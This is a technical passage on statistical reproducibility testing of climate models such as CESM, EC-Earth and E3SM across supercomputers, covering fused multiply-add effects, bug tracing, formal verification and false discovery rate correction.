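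A failure on every machine therefore points to the code, while a failure on only one points to that machine's hardware or compiler, or to code that depends on them. Whenever a new test version of CESM no longer gives bit-identical results, its developers run the consistency test on all supported machines. A failure on any machine delays the release while they investigate.

### Borderline verdicts

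In 2015 Baker and colleagues tried the finished test on eight other machines, using two compilers on one of them. Mira failed again, this time narrowly, as did Blue Waters at the University of Illinois and Eos at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

The type of machine did not explain the results, because Blue Waters and Eos each had a close relative that passed.

| Machine | Type and compiler | Failing components | Verdict |
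|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | IBM Blue Gene/Q, IBM compiler | 5 | Fail |
| Blue Waters | Cray XE6, PGI compiler | 5 | Fail |
| Hopper | Cray XE6, PGI compiler | 1 | Pass |
| Eos | Cray XC30, Intel compiler | 4 | Fail |
| Edison | Cray XC30, Intel compiler | 1 | Pass |

The three failures are unlikely to be bad luck. If all nine combinations of machine and compiler were harmless and each had a 0.5% chance of failing, the probability of three or more failures would be about one in 100,000. Even if each had a 3% chance, which might be more accurate for a small ensemble, the probability would be about 0.2%.

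Baker and colleagues examined two machines, Mira and Blue Waters, more closely, using eight sets of three runs each and four reference ensembles. The sets differed only in tiny changes to the starting temperatures, yet on both machines some sets passed and others failed, whichever ensemble they were compared with.

A machine with a 0.5% failure rate would pass all eight experiments 96% of the time, and a machine with a serious fault would probably fail all eight. Mira and Blue Waters had split results, so they probably differed from Yellowstone by a small but real amount, close to the limit of what the test could detect. Baker and colleagues were more cautious, and added that a detectable difference might not matter for the long-term climate.

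The result of a single test on such a machine depends partly on chance. The test is also easy to abuse. If half of all attempts fail, a user who tries three times has a seven in eight chance of getting at least one pass to report. The team's later work reported failure rates from 30 runs, which are much more informative about a borderline machine than a single verdict.

### How FMA changes a result

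The explanation for Mira came in 2016. Milroy and colleagues recount in *Nine time steps* that Mira's results were statistically distinguishable from the reference runs when FMA was on but passed when it was off.

FMA computes a×b+c with one rounding instead of two. Suppose a decimal machine keeps three significant digits, and a program computes a×b, stores the result, and later subtracts the stored value from a×b. The answer should be zero. With a = 1.23 and b = 4.56, the exact product is 5.6088, which the machine stores as 5.61.

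- With separate instructions, the machine computes the product again, rounds it to 5.61 again, and gets 5.61 − 5.61 = 0.
- With FMA, it keeps the exact product until after the subtraction and gets 5.6088 − 5.61 = −0.0012.

Both machines rounded correctly wherever the standard required it. FMA is usually more accurate, but here it is less accurate because it compares an unrounded product with a rounded one. Ahn and colleagues describe this case algebraically and mention another from William Kahan, in which multiplying a complex number by its conjugate no longer gives a purely real number.

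It is less obvious why such small differences affect a simulated climate. Changing the compiler or switching off optimisation also alters the rounding, yet CESM still passes the test. One possible reason is that FMA can introduce the same error at the same place in every run. If a program relies on a value being exactly zero and always gets a small negative number, it may take the wrong branch every time, whereas ordinary rounding errors vary in direction. Ahn and colleagues do not identify such a branch in CESM, but they suspect that parts of the code are unstable or overly sensitive, and say that ideally someone would redesign them.

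### Summit, Cheyenne and Derecho

FMA soon caused problems on more ordinary machines. Edison's Intel Ivy Bridge processors did not have it, but the next two generations, Haswell and Broadwell, did. Milroy and colleagues tested CESM on Summit, a Haswell cluster at the University of Colorado Boulder, and on Cheyenne, the Broadwell machine that replaced Yellowstone at NCAR. Slides from CESM (2024) gave figures for another atmosphere model, MPAS, on NCAR's newer machine, Derecho. The table gives the share of three-run groups that failed the short test.

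| Machine | Model | FMA on | FMA off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | CESM | 77.2% | 0.0% |
| Cheyenne | CESM | 92.2% | 2.1% |
| Derecho | MPAS | 37.9% | 0.15% |

The one-year CESM test gave the same result. Both machines failed it with FMA on and passed with it off, so the effect lasted beyond the first few hours of simulated time.

The setting on Cheyenne made a bigger difference than the one on Summit. The team turned off only FMA on Summit, while on Cheyenne they turned off AVX2, a larger group of instructions and optimisations that includes FMA. Some of Cheyenne's 92.2% may therefore come from other parts of AVX2. The Derecho figure is not directly comparable with either, since it comes from a different model with its own ensemble.

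In MPAS, switching to a mathematically equivalent order of operations in the convection code caused 1.67% of groups to fail, and increasing the number of processor cores from 36 to 96 caused 0.2% to fail. FMA had a far larger effect than either, even though all three changes affect only the rounding.

As Ahn and colleagues stress, none of this shows that the results with FMA are wrong. The reference runs for CESM came from Yellowstone, whose Sandy Bridge processors were too old to have FMA, so all of them were made without it, even when the ensemble included three compilers. If NCAR had bought Cheyenne first and built the ensemble there with FMA on, Yellowstone's results would presumably have been the ones that disagreed.

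This also weakens the rule about counting machines. In 2015 a developer could have mistaken Mira's failure for a quirk of one IBM computer. Three years later the same cause was producing failures on standard Intel hardware, though the relevant code had been just as sensitive in 2015.

### Searching by hand

More than ten people spent several months on the failure of the CESM port to Mira. *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* (Milroy, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes how they found the cause. They first measured how much each output variable contributed to the failures. The most affected variables led them to the Morrison–Gettelman microphysics, the part of the atmosphere model that calculates how cloud droplets and ice crystals form and grow.

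They then used a tool called KGen to extract this part as a small standalone program, so they could compare its internal variables on Yellowstone and Mira without running the whole climate model. Several variables differed substantially, and the team attributed the differences to FMA. One of these variables, nctend, also differed between Yellowstone and Intel's Haswell processors, which confirmed that the problem was not specific to Mira.

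SixTrack's developers had also traced a discrepancy to a single operation, but they could look for the first step at which two runs differed. That does not work for CESM, because nearly every variable usually differs from the start. Investigators have to work out which of the many differences matter.

### Turning the program into a graph

Milroy and colleagues wanted to automate this search. Their method reduces the number of suspects in stages.

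They begin by removing code that cannot be responsible. Only about 820 of the roughly 2,400 modules (files of related code) go into the version of the model they tested. Another tool shows which parts of the code have run by the second time step, and they can ignore the rest because the short test already detects the problem by then. This leaves about 660,000 of the 1.5 million lines.

Next they select the output variables that the problem affects most. They can standardise each variable and pick those whose typical values differ most between the accepted and failing runs. Or they can use the lasso, a form of logistic regression, to find a small set of variables, usually about five, that best separates the two groups.

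They then convert the source code into a dependency graph. Each variable becomes a point, and each assignment adds arrows from the variables it uses to the variable it sets. A line such as "rain = cloud water × rate" adds arrows from "cloud water" and "rate" to "rain". The full graph has about 100,000 points and 170,000 arrows. They follow the arrows backwards from the affected outputs and discard every variable that has no influence on them. In most of the experiments, this left a little over 4,000 variables.

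To narrow these down, the program divides the graph into communities, groups of variables with many connections among themselves and few to the rest. It then ranks the variables in each community by centrality. A variable ranks highly if many others feed into it, especially others that rank highly themselves, much as a search engine ranks web pages. An error somewhere in the community is likely to reach the highly ranked variables, so they are good places to look for it.

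The last stage is to record the values of the top ten or so variables in each community, in one accepted run and one failing run. If any of them differ between the runs, the cause must lie among the variables that lead to them, and the program discards the rest. If none differ, it discards everything that leads to them. It repeats this until few enough variables remain for a person to read the code.

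### How well the search works

Milroy and colleagues tested the method on problems whose causes they already knew. In the easiest case, they changed 0.20 to 2.00 in a line of code that affected only one output variable. That variable stood out by a factor of more than a thousand, and the graph behind it contained only 14 variables.

A mistyped digit in the formula for the saturation pressure of water vapour was harder to find. Much of the atmosphere model uses this formula, and the variables it affects are so closely connected that the search stopped making progress after two rounds, with a large group of them left. When the team replaced the random number generator, the search came close to one of the two places where the model uses random numbers. It missed the other because the lasso had not selected the output variables that would have led to it.

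For the FMA problem, they compared runs on Cheyenne with AVX2 on and off. KGen had already identified 42 variables in the microphysics that changed noticeably. Only five were in the graph that led to the affected outputs, but four of those were among the 15 most central variables in their community. One was nctend, which the investigators had found by hand. According to Ahn and colleagues, this analysis took less than an hour on a single processor.

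The comparison with several months of work by ten people overstates the method's advantage, because the team knew the answer in advance. They also only simulated the last stage. They checked whether the graph contained a path from the known cause to the variables they would have recorded, but didn't record values from a running model. In 2023, Hammerling and colleagues called the approach "Promising, but still a long way to go!" and still listed the repeated narrowing as the next step to implement.

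Another experiment used actual runs, so it is stronger evidence that the graph captures something real. The team ranked whole modules by centrality and switched off AVX2 in only 50 of the graph's 561 modules.

| Modules without AVX2 | Share of tests failed |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| The 50 largest | 86% |
| 50 at random (average of ten selections) | 83% |
| The 50 most central | 8% |
| All | 2% |

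Switching off AVX2 in the right 50 modules removed nearly all the failures. This fix is practical because the rest of the model can keep using the faster instructions.

Ahn and colleagues suggest checking the remaining suspect code with FLiT, a tool that searches by bisection. FLiT compiles every source file twice, once with trusted settings and once with the suspect ones, and builds programs that mix the two. If a program with half its files in the suspect version gives a different result, FLiT splits that half, and so on until it reaches a single file. It can then do the same with the functions inside the file. For N files of which k cause differences, the number of runs grows roughly as k × log N, so a library of about 100 files needs around seven runs for each file that causes a difference.

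In MFEM, a library for engineering simulations, FLiT traced a 193% change in a result to one simple function that multiplies matrices. FLiT assumes that each culprit causes a difference on its own, and includes a check of this assumption. FLiT also requires a program whose results can be compared within a tolerance. That rules out a full climate simulation, but a part extracted with KGen may be suitable.

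### Proving that code is correct

All these methods compare new results with old ones, so they cannot help when a change is supposed to alter the results, or when the old results were also wrong. *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (Altuntas, Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes formal verification for such cases. A developer specifies a property that the program must always have, and a tool tries to prove mathematically that it holds for all permitted inputs.

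Their example is a widely used scheme for vertical mixing in the ocean. The scheme calculates a coefficient K that must always be positive. Earlier work with a theorem prover had found that K could become negative and proved that a corrected version of the scheme was sound. Altuntas and colleagues repeated the exercise with CIVL, which is easier to use. They wrote a short model of the scheme in a language similar to C. CIVL treats the model's variables as symbols that can take any allowed value, so one check covers infinitely many inputs.

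CIVL found the defect in less than a second. It then checked the corrected version in 1.5 seconds and found no violation, allowing up to three repetitions of each of the scheme's two loops. The earlier proof was stronger because it covered any number of repetitions, but a proof takes much more effort than running CIVL, which is automatic. Altuntas and colleagues therefore recommend using CIVL first and attempting a full proof only after the obvious errors are fixed.

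A whole climate model is far too large for this, so they suggest checking one process at a time on a single grid cell and its neighbours. They also propose reasoning mostly with real numbers instead of floating-point numbers, because rounding makes proofs much harder. In real arithmetic a×b+c has only one value, with or without FMA, so such a proof would not have revealed why Mira's results differed in 2015. It could also have missed the earlier byte-order error, since a simplified model of the cloud generator would probably not represent how a machine stores numbers.

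## A model whose results changed with the machine: EC-Earth 3.1

CESM's developers compare every new machine with a reference configuration. The European groups that share the Earth system model EC-Earth produce results for the same project on several supercomputers, none of which serves as the reference. They needed to know whether runs from two machines could count as runs of one model. Massonnet and colleagues found that version 3.1 of EC-Earth simulated different climates on two machines, while version 3.2 passed the test.

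### Why the runs had to be interchangeable

EC-Earth takes part in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling groups around the world run the same experiments and compare the results. Keller, Alerany Solé and Acosta (2025), in *Replicability in Earth System Models*, put the sixth phase, CMIP6, at about 40,000 simulated years. A climate model typically simulates 1 to 15 years a day, so groups have to spread the work over many machines. The EC-Earth consortium of 27 institutions divides its CMIP6 runs among several members. It considers bit-identical results on different machines generally infeasible and asks for statistical consistency instead.

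Suppose one centre simulates a low-emissions future and another simulates a high-emissions one. If the model's climate also differs slightly between their machines, nobody can tell how much of the difference between the two simulations comes from emissions. The same problem arises if the centres pool their runs into one large ensemble, because part of the spread then comes from the machines.

The centres also wanted to exchange starting states. The deep ocean adjusts so slowly that a model may have to run for centuries before its climate settles, and groups can save a lot of computing if one of them does this run and shares the result. Massonnet and colleagues began by asking whether someone could continue a simulation on another machine without changing the simulated climate.

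### The protocol

After confirming that repeated runs on one machine gave bit-for-bit identical results, the researchers ran five 20-year simulations on each of two machines. All ten started from the same atmosphere and sea ice and used the same conditions every year, with greenhouse gases at their 1850 level. To create an ensemble, the researchers added five different patterns of random changes, typically a ten-thousandth of a degree, to the sea surface temperature. They used the same five patterns on both machines, so each run had a counterpart on the other machine with exactly the same starting state.

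The 20-year length was a compromise between computing time and noise. Massonnet and colleagues cite a study by Hawkins and others of simulations in which carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year. In these simulations, global temperature has a 7.8% chance of falling over a given ten years despite the warming, but only a 0.1% chance over 20.

They compared 13 variables, including air temperature, rainfall, wind, sea surface temperature, salinity and sea ice. Like the developers of CESM's ocean test, they avoided global averages, which can hide regional differences. They measured how far each run's 20-year average was from observations at every grid point, and combined these distances into one score per variable. Keller and colleagues write the score in this form:

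S = √( Σ wᵢ × ((xᵢ − yᵢ) / σᵢ)² )

Here xᵢ is the run's average at grid point i, yᵢ is the observed average, σᵢ is the standard deviation of the observations over time, and wᵢ is the point's share of the Earth's surface.

The observations serve only as a fixed reference. They come from recent decades and the simulations represent 1850, so the score cannot be used to judge how good the model is. The score can also miss differences between runs. For example, a run that is one degree too warm everywhere gets the same score as one that is one degree too cold, although their climates differ by two degrees. Maps of the differences, which the researchers also drew, would reveal this.

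Each variable then has five scores from each machine. The researchers used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether both sets could come from the same distribution. The test measures how far apart the two sets are and does not assume a normal distribution. If the machine makes no difference, the scores from the two machines can be interleaved in 252 equally likely ways. All five scores from one machine lie above all five from the other in only two of these, so complete separation has a probability of 0.8%. If cases with one run out of place also count as a difference, the false positive rate rises to 7.9%. No cut-off gives a rate between these two, so the actual rate cannot be the 5% that Massonnet and colleagues chose.

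One machine belonged to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), and the other, MareNostrum3, was in Barcelona.

| | ECMWF | MareNostrum3 |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Cray XC30 | IBM dx360 M4 |
| Processors | Intel Ivy Bridge | Intel Sandy Bridge |
| Compiler | Intel 14.0.1 | Intel 13.0.1 |
| Communication and mathematical libraries | Cray | Intel |
| Processor cores for version 3.1 | 598 | 512 |
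| Processor cores for version 3.2 | 432 | 416 |

Several things therefore changed at once. The researchers changed only how they divided the globe among processors and found no detectable difference, which ruled out that cause. Fused multiply-adds, which caused CESM's trouble on Mira, cannot be responsible either, because neither type of processor has them.

### Two versions, two outcomes

Version 3.1 failed on four of the 13 variables. If the 13 tests were independent and each had a 5% false positive rate, four or more failures would occur by chance about once in 300 comparisons. The variables influence one another, so the true rate is probably higher. The differences in sea ice and sea surface temperature were also very large, and a map of air temperature showed differences over the ocean around Antarctica. In September, when the ice there is near its greatest extent, the runs on MareNostrum3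 had much less of it than those on the other machine. The two machines' averages differed by more than twice the spread among the five runs on either machine.

Massonnet and colleagues rightly call this a clear case, unlike CESM's borderline failures. Even the total size of the output files differed, at 141.8 gigabytes on one machine and 141.6 on the other.

Version 3.2 passed on all 13 variables. The two machines gave statistically different air temperatures at only 1% of grid points, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The researchers had deliberately used a strict compiler setting at ECMWF, which follows every rule of IEEE 754, and a looser one in Barcelona, which allows some optimisations. This difference made the test harder to pass. The strict setting makes the model almost 4% slower on either machine, and the researchers saw no sign in this comparison that it was necessary.

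### The suspected cause

Like SixTrack's developers, the researchers looked for the first sign of the difference, and they found it in the saltiness of the sea surface on the first simulated day. In the MareNostrum3 run, the water was fresher in long bands along parts of the Antarctic coast and saltier across the rest of the Southern Ocean. The bands lined up closely with the model's grid, which suggests a fault in the program, since natural patterns have no reason to follow the grid.

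Saltier surface water could explain the missing ice. Fresher water is lighter and normally forms a layer on top of saltier water. If the surface becomes saltier, this layering weakens, and warmer water from below can mix upwards and prevent ice from forming in autumn and winter.

Massonnet and colleagues suspect a fault in the part of the ocean model that adds fresh water from rivers and the land. They think the program uses an array, a list of numbers, without declaring it properly. The compiler then fills the array with a value, perhaps 0 on one machine and 9999 on another. Each compiler would use the same value every time, which would also explain why repeated runs on one machine matched perfectly.

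Another clue is that version 3.1 could run only with the compiler option -fpe0 turned off. This option stops a program when it divides by zero or performs some other invalid operation, so the model was probably continuing after errors that should have stopped it.

The evidence for a bug is therefore strong, but only circumstantial evidence points to this particular one. The researchers say that the difference in runoff still needs investigation, and they do not report repairing the array in version 3.1 and repeating the test. Their explanation also does not account for the saltier water far from the coast on the first day, because a disturbance at the coast could not have travelled that far in a day. Version 3.2's success does not show that this bug was the cause, because that version also had a newer ocean model, more ocean layers, a more detailed treatment of sea ice and a different way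 of connecting the components.

It is also unclear whether either machine's result was correct. MareNostrum3's ice cover looks worse, but ECMWF's was also low compared with the 15 to 20 million square kilometres observed today. If the program used an undefined value, its source code did not define a correct result.

### What five runs could have missed

Massonnet and colleagues calculated that a test with five runs per machine detects a difference at least 80% of the time only if the averages are two or more standard deviations apart. Keller and colleagues found that the same test needed a difference of about three standard deviations when the numbers were normally distributed. The results may differ because of the cut-off, since requiring the two sets of runs to be completely separate makes differences harder to detect.

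Real changes in climate can be much smaller than that. Keller and colleagues examined 100 runs of CESM version 2, all from one supercomputer. Half of them used smoothed figures for emissions from burning vegetation between 1997 and 2014. For the variables they plotted, the smoothing shifted the climate of 1990–2014 by a median of 0.15 to 0.38 standard deviations, depending on the variable. If a change of machine had an effect of this size on EC-Earth 3.2, five runs would usually be too few to detect it.

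Twenty years may also be too short. All the runs began from nearly the same ocean state, and the ocean changes slowly, so they may have sampled only part of the range of climates the model can produce. A fault that slowly warmed the deep ocean could remain hidden for decades. The salinity error in version 3.1 was easy to catch because it appeared at the surface on the first day.

### Earlier measurements of machine effects

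Before EC-Earth's test, most evidence suggested that changing the machine was harmless. The largest study, *Association of parameter, software, and hardware variation with large-scale behavior* (Knight and colleagues, 2007), analysed more than 57,000 runs from climateprediction.net. Volunteers ran the model on computers with many combinations of hardware and software, and the runs also differed in their starting states and in ten of the model's parameters. The study looked at climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

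Hardware and software had a detectable effect, but it was small compared with that of the parameters. One parameter alone, which controls how clouds mix with the surrounding air, was associated with 30% of the variation in climate sensitivity. Knight and colleagues concluded that a change of computer could be treated like a small change in the starting state. They had so many runs that they could detect far smaller effects than a comparison of five runs with five could. But their result is an average over a range of ordinary computers, so it does not rule out a serious fault on one of them.

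Hong, Koo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for weather and seasonal forecasts in *An evaluation of the software system dependency of a global atmospheric model* (2013). They ran a Korean model called GRIMs in 20 computing environments and got only ten distinct results. Two different machines gave bit-for-bit identical results if they used the same compiler and communication library, so software mattered more than hardware. The number of processors made no difference. Earlier, results had differed between processor counts, which revealed a bug in the parallel code.

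Hong and colleagues then measured how far the ten results diverged. Forecasters often track the altitude at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, which is about 5.5 kilometres. On a 200-kilometre grid, the standard deviation of this altitude across the ten results was 3.2 metres after five days and 10.6 metres after ten. On a 50-kilometre grid, it was 2.7 metres after five days and 16.2 metres after ten. For a severe rainstorm over Korea, the heaviest daily rainfall averaged 288 millimetres and varied by only 1.6%.

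For the summer of 1996, the researchers compared ten runs on different software systems with ten runs from different starting dates. Average global rainfall ranged from 3.388 to 3.397 millimetres a day across the software systems and from 3.387 to 3.395 across the starting dates. They suggested that forecasters could enlarge an ensemble by running it on different software. EC-Earth 3.1 shows the risk of doing this without a test, because a bug on one system would look like natural uncertainty.

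### Differences that take decades to settle

In December 2012 a French climate institute, IPSL, lost the supercomputer that had produced many of its results for CMIP5, the previous phase of the project. Its modellers wanted to know whether they could finish their studies on other machines. In *Comparaison du climat préindustriel du modèle IPSL-CM5A-LR sur différents calculateurs*, Servonnat, Foujols and colleagues (2013) used a 1,900-year simulation from the old machine as their standard. They repeatedly picked two periods from it at random and measured how much the average climates of the two periods differed. This showed how large a difference chaos alone could produce over 20 years, 50 years or longer.

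They then ran the model for 100 to 200 years on four other machines, and once more on the old one with the work divided differently. Temperature stayed within the expected range on every machine. On a machine called Curie, rainfall was within the range when averaged over more than 70 years, but outside it for some shorter periods. On another, Titane, air pressure at sea level was near or beyond the edge of the range for periods of 70 to 115 years. The modellers extended three runs from 100 to 200 years to find out whether the model was drifting towards a different climate on Titane. They found that it was not, because pressure over Antarctica had fallen for about 50 years and then slowly recovered, as it sometimes does in this model.

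If Servonnat and colleagues had stopped at 100 years, they might have attributed a natural fluctuation to Titane. Their rainfall result provides little evidence that Curie's climate was the same, because a simulation of the twentieth century also passed the test, even though global warming made its climate different. Its rainfall was within the expected range for periods longer than 70 years.

Britain's CMIP6 model, HadGEM3-GC3.1, is a later example. Its developers checked a port from the Met Office's supercomputer to another machine, ARCHER, with 50 pairs of 24-hour runs and found no significant problem. *Machine dependence and reproducibility for coupled climate simulations* (Guarino, Sime and colleagues, 2020) then compared 200 simulated years from each machine. Ten-year averages differed by up to 0.2 °C in global air temperature and 1.2 million square kilometres in Antarctic sea ice.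 Even over 100 years, the differences near West Antarctica exceeded the estimated natural variability. El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific that affects weather around the world, sometimes occurred on one machine while its cold counterpart, La Niña, occurred on the other.

Over the full 200 years, the differences were within natural variability. The largest differences in global averages shrank roughly in proportion to T^(−2/3), where T is the number of years averaged, so they were about a seventh as large over 200 years as over ten. Guarino and colleagues therefore recommend simulations of at least 200 years, although some CMIP6 experiments require only 100 or fewer. Simulating 200 years on ARCHER took about four months.

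They also compared the two halves of each machine's run and found similarly large differences, so the disagreement after 100 years was not evidence against ARCHER. The model varies so much that one century is a poor sample of its climate on any machine. An ensemble on each machine, as in EC-Earth's protocol, shows this variation directly, and its runs can proceed at the same time. But an ensemble cannot fully replace a long run if the error takes a century to develop.

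### Presumed different until shown otherwise

Massonnet and colleagues conclude that modellers should assume a model is not replicable on a new machine until they have shown that it is. The other studies found that changing the machine mattered no more than changing the starting state, but they mostly measured the effect of rounding in programs that work. EC-Earth's researchers were worried about bugs, which large models nearly always contain and which may do different things on different machines. Evidence that rounding is harmless is therefore a weak reason to assume that a model will be replicable on a new machine.

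Following the presumption also takes little computation. One test needs 200 simulated years, a tiny part of what CMIP6 required, and may reveal a fault that affects every later result. Massonnet and colleagues recommend running the test after every port and always compiling with -fpe0 or its equivalent. That flag would have stopped version 3.1 before anyone compared climates. Outsiders could not easily repeat the team's test, because ECMWF restricts access to the code of its atmosphere model.

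No statistical test can show that two climates are identical, so the presumption needs a stated limit on how large a difference is acceptable. To find one, Keller and colleagues split the 100 runs from a single supercomputer into two halves and compared them over a period in which both had the same emissions. For each variable they plotted, the median difference was between 0.11 and 0.16 standard deviations, so they propose treating two climates as the same if they differ by no more than 0.2 standard deviations. This limit comes from CESM, and they caution that other models may need a different one.

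Their new test combines four kinds of score with four statistical tests. They report that with five runs per machine, it can detect a difference of 1 standard deviation, compared with 1.7 for the earlier protocol. Twenty runs lower this to about 0.35 and 50 runs to about 0.3, still above their limit of 0.2. However, applying all four statistical tests to identical toy data raised the false positive rate to as much as 9%.

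How strict the test should be depends on its purpose. Keller and colleagues argue that short tests like CESM's are suitable for a programmer checking daily changes to the code, who needs the model to produce only an acceptable climate. Someone who compares two emissions scenarios run on different machines needs the climates to match much more closely. EC-Earth now runs its protocol routinely, and Keller and colleagues cite later work in which changing the compiler's options alone significantly altered some of the model's climate variables. CMIP7 will include simulations on grids as fine as 25 kilometres, where large ensembles are hardest to run.

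## How often a statistical test errs: nightly checks of the E3SM climate model

The developers of E3SM, the US Department of Energy's climate model, run statistical tests on it every night. They have measured how often the main test raises a false alarm and how often it misses a real change.

### What runs each night

In *Moving Beyond Bit-for-bit*, Kennedy, Caldwell and colleagues sort changes to E3SM's code into three kinds. Some leave every bit of the results unchanged. Some change the digits but not the climate, as a port should. Others change the climate, for example by treating clouds in a new way. Only the third kind needs a long review by experts, but the developers had no reliable way to recognise it, so they had to review every change that altered any bits.

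*Improvements in Reproducibility Testing Through False Discovery Rate Correction* (Kelleher and Mahajan, 2023) describes E3SM's nightly suite of hundreds of tests, run on several machines. Most of them check for bit-for-bit identical results. One test stops a simulation after six days, restarts it, and checks that it continues exactly as an uninterrupted run would. Others change the number of processors or threads. For changes that alter the bits, E3SM has three statistical tests of its atmosphere model.

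*A new and inexpensive non-bit-for-bit solution reproducibility test* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the time-step convergence test, which needs only about ten simulated minutes. A climate model moves forward in time steps, and its results should approach a limit as the steps get shorter. The test measures how far runs with two-second steps are from reference runs with one-second steps. New code fails if it is further from the reference than the accepted code is. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot detect mistakes in quantities the model calculates only for its output, because these never affect the simulated atmosphere.

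The perturbation-growth test was developed from PerGro, the check that stopped working for CESM because small differences grew too fast. The new test compares the accepted and new models after each parameterization within a single time step, so a failure also shows which parameterization caused it.

Both tests need little computing time, but they are far too short to show a slow effect. The third test, MVK (for multi-testing Kolmogorov–Smirnov), therefore compares whole simulated years.

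### The year-long test

Kelleher and Mahajan (2026) describe how MVK works in *Enhanced climate reproducibility testing with false discovery rate correction*. The developers keep a reference ensemble of 30 runs, which they replace whenever they approve a change meant to alter the simulated climate. Every night, the system makes 30 new runs with the current code. All the runs start with tiny random differences in temperature and last 14 months, but the test uses only the last 12. The grid is very coarse, with cells about 7.5 degrees wide, so simulating the night's 35 years takes only an hour and three quarters on 30 nodes (the separate computers that make up a supercomputer).

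The program averages each of about 120 variables over the globe and the year. Each variable then has 30 values from the reference runs and 30 from the new ones, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two sets. EC-Earth's researchers used the same test on five runs from each machine. It measures the distance

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

where F₁(x) is the share of reference runs with a value of at most x, and F₂(x) is the same share for the new runs. Suppose 20 of the 30 reference runs have an average cloud cover of at most 65%, but only 9 of the new runs do. The two shares differ by 11/30 at that value, and if they differ by no more than that anywhere else, D is 11/30. That is just enough for a significant difference at the 5% level.

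Finally, the program counts the variables that differ significantly. In its original form, MVK fails the new code if there are more than 13.

### Why the limit is 11 or 13

At the 5% level, 120 tests give 120 × 0.05 = 6 false rejections on average when nothing has changed. The true average is closer to four, because with 30 runs on each side D can only be a multiple of 1/30, and the test rejects at 11/30 or more, which happens by chance 3.5% of the time. A few rejections are therefore no cause for concern, but the developers need to know how many would indicate a real change.

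If the variables were independent, a limit of eight would be enough to keep the false positive rate below 5%. But many of them rise and fall together, as in CESM, so false rejections tend to come in groups. The average number of false rejections stays the same, but very high and very low counts become more common, so the limit has to be higher.

E3SM's developers found the limit by experiment. They made 150 runs of an early version of the model, repeatedly drew two groups of 30 at random, and counted the variables that differed. In 95% of the draws, the count was 13 or less. Kelleher and Mahajan repeated this for version 2.1 with 17 ensembles of 120 runs each. The limit ranged from 10 to 13 across the ensembles, and they chose the median, 11.

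Those 2,040 runs took about 3,700 node-hours, compared with 53 for one nightly test. A major change to the model can alter how much its variables fluctuate, so the developers would have to repeat them occasionally.

Counting variables also ignores how much each one differs. A variable just past the 5% level counts as much as one that has changed beyond doubt. If a mistake drastically changed five variables and left the rest unchanged, the count would usually stay within the limit, and the faulty model would pass.

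### The Benjamini–Hochberg correction

Kelleher and Mahajan replaced the limit with a correction that the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. It uses each variable's p-value, the probability of a distance at least as large as the observed one if nothing has changed. The program sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × k/m

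The first k variables then count as different, and the new code fails if there is even one.

With 120 variables, the code fails if the smallest p-value is at most 0.0004, or the second smallest is at most 0.0008, or the tenth smallest is at most 0.004, and so on. It can therefore fail because one variable has changed drastically or because many have changed moderately. One variable can cause a failure by itself only if its D is at least 16/30, instead of 11/30.

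The correction limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false rejections among all rejections. If nothing has changed, every rejection is false, so this share is 100% whenever there is at least one rejection and zero otherwise. The average share is then the probability of a false alarm, which the correction keeps at or below 5%, so the developers no longer need thousands of runs to find a limit.

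Benjamini and Hochberg's original proof assumed independent tests, but climate variables are not independent. Several referees raised this about the preprint of Kelleher and Mahajan's paper, *Enhanced Climate Reproducibility Testing with False Discovery Rate Correction* (2025). In the published version, Kelleher and Mahajan reply that later research found independence is not strictly necessary. Their measurements are more convincing, because they come from the model's real, correlated variables. When they drew pairs of groups from the same ensemble, the corrected test raised a false alarm in 3.3% of cases on average. The old test did so in 4.8%, which is close to 5% because they had chosen its limit using the same runs.

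At those rates, developers who run the test every night can expect a false alarm about once a month with the correction and once every three weeks without it. Each time, somebody may end up looking for a bug that does not exist.

### Fifty-three nights without a change

For 53 nights, the bit-for-bit tests showed that the model had not changed, so any MVK failure was a false alarm. MVK could still fail because the new runs had different random starting temperatures from the reference runs. The old test raised four false alarms (7.5% of nights) and the corrected test raised one (1.9%).

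The two tests failed on different nights. The old test's count reached 15 on two of the nights, but no single variable differed enough to fail the corrected test. The corrected test failed because of one variable, the amount of an organic aerosol near the surface, on a night when the old test passed.

A referee rightly called 53 days quite short. A test with a false positive rate of 5% would raise four or more false alarms in 53 nights about 27% of the time, and one or none about 25% of the time, so both results are compatible with the same rate. The nights are also not independent, because the system compares each night's runs with the same 30 reference runs, and an unusual reference ensemble would cause repeated false alarms. The thousands of random draws are much better evidence that the correction helps.

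Both methods had higher failure rates in an earlier record, from December 2022 to April 2023, when 16.8% of nightly comparisons failed the old test and 10.1% failed the corrected one. In their 2023 slides, Kelleher and Mahajan report that several of the failures came from bit-identical code, but they do not say how many, so some may have been real changes. They also suggest using the same random starting differences every night, so that unchanged code would give the same result each time.

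MVK has also caught real mistakes, in two cases. In the first, developers adjusted the chemistry of cloud water and trace gases and expected no effect on the climate. Many variables changed, and an investigation found that the new code affected how clouds and airborne particles interact, which in turn affected the balance of incoming and outgoing radiation. In the second, an update meant to make the ozone chemistry more consistent raised ozone levels in the lower atmosphere. Both changes failed the old and corrected versions of the test, and the developers withdrew and reworked the code each time.

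### How large a change the test can detect

Mahajan, Kelleher and colleagues ask in *Towards Ensuring Statistical Climate Reproducibility of Earth System Models*, "What does it mean if the test is a pass?" The answer depends on the test's statistical power. To measure that power, Kelleher and Mahajan changed one model parameter by a known amount, made 120 runs with the change, and randomly drew 30 of them and 30 unchanged runs to compare. They repeated the draw 1,000 times for each change and counted how often the test returned a fail.

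| Parameter | Change | Old test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast vertical air motions die away in the cloud scheme | 1% | 3–4% | 3–4% |
| | 5% | more than 80% | more than 90% |
| | 10% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Drag from air waves above mountains | 1% | 3–4% | 3–4% |
| | 10% | about 6% | about 8% |
| | 40% | more than 90% | more than 90% |

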